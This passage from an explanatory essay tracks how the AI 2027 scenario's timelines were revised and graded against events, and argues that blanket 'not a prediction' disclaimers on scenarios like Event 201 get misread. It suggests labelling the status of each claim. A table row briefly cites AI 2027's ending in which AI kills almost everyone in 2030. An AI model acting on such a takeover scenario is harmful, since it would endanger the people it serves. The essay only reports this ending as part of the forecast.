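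Newspapers reported the change as a retreat, and several exaggerated it by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years. That is still a large revision in nine months, and a government that had planned around the original date would have needed to know about it.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August the team estimated this date in two more ways, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Both gave results similar to those of the time-horizon method. The team found this somewhat encouraging, but warned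 that the modellers might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

The scenario makes many dated claims, so people can check it against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In April 2026 an outside reader's *AI 2027 tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, with four behind and most of the rest still emerging or too early to test. By August, the AI Futures Project put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario was roughly right about how far Chinese systems trailed American ones, but wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

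On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter, but put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. The original date therefore looks much better than it did in January, when newspapers were reporting that it had been abandoned. The record so far supports the forecast of fast progress in AI. It is much weaker evidence for the story's account of what a superhuman AI would do, because that part has not yet been tested.

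### Dates, death tolls and named diseases

"Not a prediction" was an accurate description of Event 201, but both admirers and conspiracy theorists still misread the exercise. The same description would have been false for *AI 2027*. Kahn faced a different problem, because his critics objected to his planning for a war whether or not he expected one.

These cases cannot show how often a disclaimer fails, because the evidence comes from headlines, fact checks and social media posts, which mostly cover people who misunderstood. None of it is experimental. A researcher could test a disclaimer by giving two groups the same scenario, adding the disclaimer for only one, and asking both how likely the event is. There is some reason to expect the disclaimer to have a modest effect at best. Analysts in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave a higher probability to the more detailed story, and Dame Deirdre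 Hine recorded unease that people could mistake even an official worst case for a prediction.

Removing the details would prevent some of the misreading, but it could make the scenario less useful. The organisers of Event 201 could have avoided a coincidence by not specifying the type of virus. But British planners were hampered by the lack of a coronavirus scenario, and they would not have learned from one with an unspecified pathogen that they needed more contact tracers. The disease is worth naming if it affects which precautions would work.

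A death toll helps planners work out how many hospital beds or vaccines a country would need, but a single figure such as 65 million looks like an estimate. Organisers could give two or three tolls and explain next to the figures that they were chosen to put different amounts of strain on the response. A reporter who copied one of the figures would then be more likely to copy the explanation too.

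Dates are often the easiest detail to remove. Officials would have learned the same lessons from the SPARS story if it had run from "year one" to "year four". *AI 2027* is an exception because its date was part of the forecast, and without a date nobody could have measured how far events were running behind.

A disclaimer that covers a whole scenario also hides the differences between the scenario's parts. Writers would inform readers better by giving the status of each main claim, as in this table.

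| Claim | What its authors meant by it |
|---|---|
| A severe pandemic will happen eventually (Event 201) | A forecast |
| A coronavirus kills 65 million people in 18 months (Event 201) | An invention for the exercise |
| AI surpasses people at all mental work in 2027 (*AI 2027*) | A forecast of one of the most likely years |
| AI kills almost everyone in 2030 (*AI 2027*) | One of two endings, with much less certain details |

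This would give a careful journalist something accurate to quote, though it would not persuade anyone who believes in a plot. Authors would also find it harder to claim credit for an invented detail that happened to come true, or to disown a forecast that failed.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. This time it used a different label, calling the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". That is true of the year in the title, but the team also forecasts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the governments had not acted.
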